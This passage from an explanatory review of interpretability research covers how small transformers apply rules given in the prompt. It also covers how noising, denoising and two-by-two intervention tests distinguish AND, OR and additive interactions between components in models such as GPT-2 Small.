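| Generalizes to new rules only | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Generalizes to both | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The number of training rules mattered most. Six-layer models began to solve new rules when trained on at least 256 rules. With fewer, they seemed to memorize the rules and use the examples to identify which one applied. As performance on new rules improved, performance on the training rules got worse.

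Models needed at least two layers to solve new rules, and two were not enough with 256 training rules. With 256, a four-layer model still did well on new rules at the end of training. A six-layer model learned to solve them but lost the ability as training continued, probably because it had enough capacity to go back to memorizing. This loss did not occur with 512 training rules. The models learned only when every batch covered all the rules equally and used the same inputs for each.

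### A partial skill

The two-layer models learned a method called ratio matching. Suppose the hidden rule is z = 2x + 3y and one example says that (4, 5) gives 23. For the new input (8, 10), both numbers have doubled, so the answer is 2 × 23 = 46, which is 17 modulo 29. The method works only if an earlier example has the same ratio of y to x. If the inputs are random, one example covers about 3% of new inputs, ten cover about 29%, and 31 cover about 65%.

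The four-layer models also learned to combine examples. If (1, 1) gives 5 and (4, 5) gives 23, then (5, 6) must give 28, because (5, 6) is the sum of (1, 1) and (4, 5). In principle, two examples with different ratios are enough to answer every question. The four-layer model used ratio matching when it had very few examples. When it had around ten, it combined them and was nearly always right.

He, Doshi and colleagues divide the task into three skills: representing the numbers, multiplying them, and adding the results. Both the two-layer and four-layer models learned the first two, using circles ordered by exponent, as in other networks that multiply. The two-layer models hardly learned to add the results. The researchers found no clear signs of addition in the four-layer models' MLPs, so they inferred this skill mainly from the models' answers and from similarities between their internal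 vectors.

Ratio matching is a chain: the model compares ratios, finds a matching example and rescales that example's answer. Combining examples is joint application, because several examples determine one output. The four-layer model also kept working on long sequences when about 40% of the examples had wrong answers, while the two-layer model failed easily. The researchers take the four-layer model's ability to tolerate a single wrong answer as a hint that it uses a weighted average of the examples.

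One informal interpretation is that these models combine heuristics that work in every context, rather than first inferring a and b and then applying them. Ratio matching is consistent with this, since doubling the inputs doubles the answer whatever a and b are. But with more examples, the four-layer model gave similar internal vectors to inputs with the same value of ax + by, which depends on the hidden rule. It could have computed these vectors by inferring a and b or by combining examples without ever representing a and b, and the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

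### When symbols have no fixed meaning

Circles work for modular arithmetic because each number always means the same thing. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) instead gave a four-layer transformer letters whose meanings changed at random in every sequence. The letters stood for elements of groups, which are sets with an operation like addition on a clock. The model read up to 200 facts such as "ab = c" and could learn what a letter meant only from those facts. It still reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on eight-element groups that were missing from training.

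When the prompt already contained the answer, one attention head usually copied it. If the question was "ab =", this head looked for "ab" and, if that was missing, for "ba". More than 97% of the time, it raised the score of whatever letter it attended to, even when that letter was wrong. In some groups, ab and ba differ, so the second search can lead to a wrong answer.

Another rule concerns the identity, the element that works like 0 in addition. If e is the identity, the answer to "ea =" must be "a". One head raises the scores of both letters in the question. The copying head also attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity, and lowers the score of e. For example, if the first head adds 3 to the scores of both letters and the copying head subtracts 3 from the score of e, only the score of "a" remains raised.

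This is joint application by addition, and Todd and colleagues could trigger the two parts separately. They changed the internal vector for an ordinary question to resemble one containing the identity, and both letters then received almost equal scores. When they also inserted a false fact suggesting that one letter was the identity, the model lowered that letter's score. The first part appeared before the second during training, and accuracy on identity questions stayed near 50%, as expected if the model were choosing between two equal candidates.

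A third method works by elimination. Suppose k, m, r and s stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in addition modulo 4, and the question is "mr =". The answer must be one of these four letters, not one from another group in the prompt, and it can't be the result of combining m with any letter other than r. If the prompt contains mk = m, mm = r and ms = k, only s is left. Adding 5 to the scores of all four letters and subtracting 5 from those of k, m and r would give s a score of 5 and every other letter 0.

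To test this, the researchers paired the set of possible letters from one sequence with the set of eliminated letters from another. They trained a procedure to find a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that carried the set of possible letters. Transferring that part between sequences produced the expected answer 99.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can combine the two sets, though the procedure selected those dimensions because they gave the expected answers.

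The model was much worse at chaining. If xg = f, gd = y and fd = z, then

xy = x(gd) = (xg)d = fd = z.

Accuracy was 60.2% with 50 facts and 56.5% with 100 on questions that could be answered through such a chain, compared with 97% and 92% on elimination questions. Chaining was also the last skill to appear in training. The 60% may partly reflect lucky guesses among the letters left after elimination.

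### Feeding a lookup into an addition circuit

Small transformers can learn to apply rules given in the prompt by chaining attention steps. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained one on functions defined by examples. For example, if A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink", then S outputs its second argument, its first and its second again, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue". The model got 94% of new problems right. Its attention heads first traced each color in the example's output to the position of its argument. They then linked those positions to the new arguments and copied the new colors in that order, without needing a separate representation of what S means.

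In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a two-layer transformer that solves problems such as "b = 17, b + 19 = ?" modulo 59. These problems chain two very different steps, looking up a variable's value and adding. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the two items to be added, here "b" and 19, to the final equals sign. At the equals sign, the second layer uses the name "b" to find 17 by query-key matching. An MLP then adds 17 and 19 using waves, as in other networks trained on modular addition.

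The lookup works because it produces 17 in the same form as if the number had been written in the sum. The vectors entering the MLP were nearly identical for "b + 19" and "17 + 19". When Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition circuit and gave it every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. The task is therefore a chain of lookup followed by addition, although the addition uses both numbers jointly.

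The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, whether written as numbers or with variables. The model got 99.4% of these right. It also scored 99.6% on sums that put a variable on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training. Generalizing this well required training on at least a quarter of all number pairs, and on at least one sum with two variables for every five with none.

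The model learned to add plain numbers within about 5,000 training steps, and the lookup then improved sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Performance on sums with variables on unfamiliar sides caught up only around step 15,000. In a simplified mathematical version of the network, the existing addition circuit can help build the lookup, because attending to the number assigned to the right variable makes the final answer more accurate. Training therefore strengthens the match between the variable's name in the sum and in its assignment.

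## Telling AND, OR and addition apart by intervention

In the circuits that apply rules from a prompt, freezing one group of heads usually removed most of the effect of the others, which suggested that the groups act in sequence instead of adding separate effects. A more general version of this test compares the output under four conditions and works for any two components.

### The two-by-two test

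Let f(both) be some measure of the output when both components work normally. Let f(first) and f(second) be its values when only that component works, and f(neither) its value when neither does. The interaction between the two components is

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

The interaction also equals [f(both) − f(second)] − [f(first) − f(neither)]. This is the effect of the first component when the second is working, minus its effect when the second is not. In a sum, each component has the same effect whether or not the other is working, so the interaction is zero.

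| How the components combine | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| First but not second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Identifying the operation requires all four values, not just the interaction. "First but not second", which resembles the veto in Othello-GPT, has the same interaction as OR.

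The four values can't distinguish a conjunction detector from a chain, in which the first component only prepares the input of the second. In both cases, disabling either component removes the whole effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes path patching, a finer intervention that changes only what one component passes to a single later component. In a chain, changing what the first component passes to the second has the same effect as disabling the first, but if both components feed a detector separately, this change has no effect.

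### Why the scale matters

Suppose "Italy" and "Spain" are the only two possible words, and two components each increase the logit difference ("Italy" minus "Spain") by 2. The table shows the probability of "Italy" for three starting points.

| Logit difference with neither | Neither | Either one | Both | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |
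| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |

The components add the same amounts to the logit difference in every row, but their combined effect on the probability looks like AND in the first row and like OR in the last. Counting correct answers exaggerates this. If the logit difference starts at −3, it reaches −1 with one component and 1 with both, so the model is right only when it has both. If it starts at −1, either component alone is enough.

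When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most. But the final normalisation can create a small interaction between components that only add, and a logit difference also rises when an intervention damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit.

The interaction also depends on where in the model it is measured. For a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), the sum that enters the ReLU has no interaction between a and b, but the output has an interaction of 1. Measuring before and after each step can therefore show where a model forms a conjunction. An interaction that appears only in the final probabilities comes from the softmax.

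### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually disable a component by patching in its output from another prompt. They call the original prompt clean and the other one corrupted. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in". Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the answer by running the model on the clean prompt and giving that component its output from the corrupted prompt. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer by running the model on the corrupted prompt and giving the component its output from the clean one.

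In terms of the four conditions, noising the first component changes "both" to "second only", while denoising it changes "neither" to "first only".

| How two inputs combine | Fall from noising one | Rise from denoising one | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | both inputs | neither |
| OR | 0 | 1 | neither | both inputs |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | both inputs | both inputs |

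With AND, corrupting either input turns the output off, and if both are corrupted, restoring only one leaves the output off. With OR, corrupting only one input leaves the output on, and if both are corrupted, restoring either one turns the output back on.

In each row, the noising effect minus the denoising effect equals the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for a single component in a transformer, with the rest of the model in place of the second component.

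They measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the task in which John buys flowers for Mary. Earlier research had grouped the heads in this circuit by function. Some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. In the corrupted prompts, no name occurred twice.

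Denoising the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Noising it lowered that difference by only 0.29, the 12th largest effect. The early heads showed the opposite pattern: nine ranked among the 26 most important heads under noising, but only one did under denoising. Researchers using only one method would have missed or underrated an important part of the circuit.

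Denoising results are also easy to misread, because denoising one part at a time can miss parts the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects everything that came before it. Denoising the head or the embedding of either word does nothing, even though noising would reveal that all of these parts matter.

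### Three kinds of gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the difference between noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit. They treat the model as a graph in which an edge carries one component's output to another. A receiver B with inputs A₁, A₂ and so on is

- an AND gate if B = A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ …, so that removing any input disables it;
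- an OR gate if B = A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …, so that any one input is enough;
- an ADDER gate if B = A₁ + A₂ + …, so that each input contributes separately.

They relate these gates to two standards for a good circuit. A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model, and complete if the model can no longer do the task without the circuit. By their reasoning, the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate, since one input is enough to activate an OR. The smallest complete circuit contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate, since removing one input is enough to disable an AND.

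The second result assumes that every gate connects directly to the output. In one of the paper's examples, an AND gate and an OR gate both feed an ADDER, and only the ADDER connects to the output. Removing the ADDER's two input edges would disable the whole circuit, so the input edges of the other gates don't need to be removed.

Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, but they differ in how they handle OR gates. A greedy search removes one edge at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes. It discards the first input of an OR gate that it tests and keeps the last, because by then no other input remains to keep the gate on. The result therefore depends on the order of the search. A faster method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge while all the others remain intact. It misses both inputs, since removing either one alone hardly changes the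 output.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if it is found only with noising, OR if it is found only with denoising, and ADDER if it is found with both. They applied this to GPT-2 Small with three search methods (ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning) and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. The three tasks were the John and Mary task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

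Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random starts. For 5,000-edge circuits on the names task, EdgePruning's noising circuits differed from one another by about 510 more edges, on average, than its combined circuits did. But with two of the three search methods, combined and noising circuits performed about equally well when run alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

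### What the gates connect

In the names task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, fed one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually combined inputs from heads with different functions, all of them necessary. An induction head, for instance, needed input both from heads that detect repeated names and from heads that attend to the previous token. ADDER gates often combined inputs from early and late layers. The final output summed the contributions of three name movers, much as subject and relation heads add their scores in factual recall.

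Other experiments partly confirm this. GPT-2 Small has backup name movers, some of which take over when the main ones fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all eleven main and backup name movers together lowered the correct name's lead by 1.30 logits, while the effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.67. Redundant heads would produce this pattern. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the individual effects.

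Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that only some backup heads act as an OR gate with the main name movers. Noising the backup head L10H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 when the main name movers were active and by 0.31 when they were disabled, as we would expect if L10H2 compensates for them. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect in both conditions, so they contribute additively with the main name movers. We therefore can't conclude that two heads form an OR gate just because they function similarly.

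The same researchers tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an early head that supplies it with information. Every pair had an AND-like interaction, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503 logits. These pairs combine different functions, as Chen and colleagues' account predicts, but the second head in each pair also uses the first one's output.

How common each gate seems to be depends on the search method. Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges with ACDC, few OR edges with EAP, and mostly ADDER edges with EdgePruning. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, and AND and OR gates had smaller, similar effects. This ordering fits other evidence that models rely heavily on addition, but the proportions vary too much between methods to be a property of GPT-2 alone.

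### How a sum can look like AND

Some of this variation comes from the cutoff. Chen and colleagues measure an edge's effect by the KL divergence between probability distributions, which, like probability, isn't linear in logits. In the example with "Italy" and "Spain", the two components add. If the logit difference starts at 0, noising one component gives a divergence of 0.07, while denoising one gives 0.43. With a cutoff of 0.1 for both searches, only the denoising search finds the components, so the method labels their sum an OR gate. If the difference starts at −4, the two divergences swap and the label becomes AND.

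Chen and colleagues also recognize that the relative sizes of the two circuits affect how edges are classified. When they compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with a much smaller denoising circuit, many ADDER edges appeared to be AND edges because the denoising search had stopped before finding them. With a much larger denoising circuit, many appeared to be OR edges instead. They therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges. But if the numbers match exactly, the number of edges found only in the noising circuit, which are classified as AND, must equal the number found only in the denoising circuit, which are classified as OR, whatever the model does.

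To check the labels, they removed one or two edges from the same receiver in circuits for the names task, 30 times for each receiver. For AND gates, removing a second edge added little damage. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. These results support the labels on average, but KL divergence can make OR and ADDER gates hard to tell apart. In the example that starts at 0, removing one of the two additive components gives a divergence of 0.07, while removing both gives 0.60, more than eight times as much.

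It is more reliable to report the four logit differences, with their uncertainty, before labelling a component as AND, OR or addition. Real components may fall between these ideal cases, and the label doesn't show the size of the interaction.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

Interventions that use a pair of prompts can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not those that make the model expect a country, which do the same thing in both prompts. For the Colosseum, changing only the landmark would miss any relation heads that ignore the subject. A full test needs prompts that change the subject alone, the relation alone, and both together.

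The size of the change matters as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that, for a smooth output measure, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is

δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change the corruption makes in the component's output, and δ_B is the change it makes in everything that bypasses the component. The matrix H holds the output function's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four conditions, and measures how curved the function is there. If the two prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small, so even a curved function can look additive.

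The rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task whose prompts differed by one word. On the names task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used different names with no repetition. For GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with different names was only 0.15. So if two components interact little when the prompts are very similar, that is weak evidence that their effects would also add under a larger change.

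Another intervention is to replace a component's output with zero. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared restoring a circuit in a corrupted run with setting the same circuit to zero in a clean run. The two effects clearly differed in size in all five cases. The interventions measure different things, so this difference doesn't mean that either measurement is wrong.

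### The limits of circuits

A circuit also depends on the task used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A circuit found on one of two tasks did not reproduce the model's behavior on both, but a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two did. A connection that looks like a spare on one task may be necessary on another, so a gate label applies only to the prompts the researchers tested.

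AND, OR and ADDER gates also don't cover components whose effect reverses depending on whether other components are working. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the heads outside the names circuit, the model's preference for the right name fell by 1.44 logits if the circuit was working but rose by 1.08 if it was not. Disabling all 144 heads therefore lowered this preference less than disabling only the 26 in the circuit. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is positive, as for AND, but an AND gate's inputs never push toward the wrong answer.

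Groups of three or more components can also interact in ways that testing pairs doesn't reveal. GPT-2 Small's attention heads form 10,296 pairs but about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, which is too many to test. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) instead averages a component's effect over sets in which it interacts with others, while holding selected later parts of the model at their normal values so that they can't compensate. This makes the search more manageable but doesn't examine every combination.

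Artificial models are a limited check on such methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction between single components and the rest of the model in 99 of 129 transformers that Tracr had compiled from programs. A method could do well on these and still fail on a trained language model. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. Researchers therefore need to compare a proposed circuit with alternatives, such as random sets of components.

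Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now puts more effort into work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. It also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

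In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is more optimistic about studying networks directly and offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, it would be easier to choose which components to test, but researchers would still have to measure whether the effects of those components add or depend on each other.
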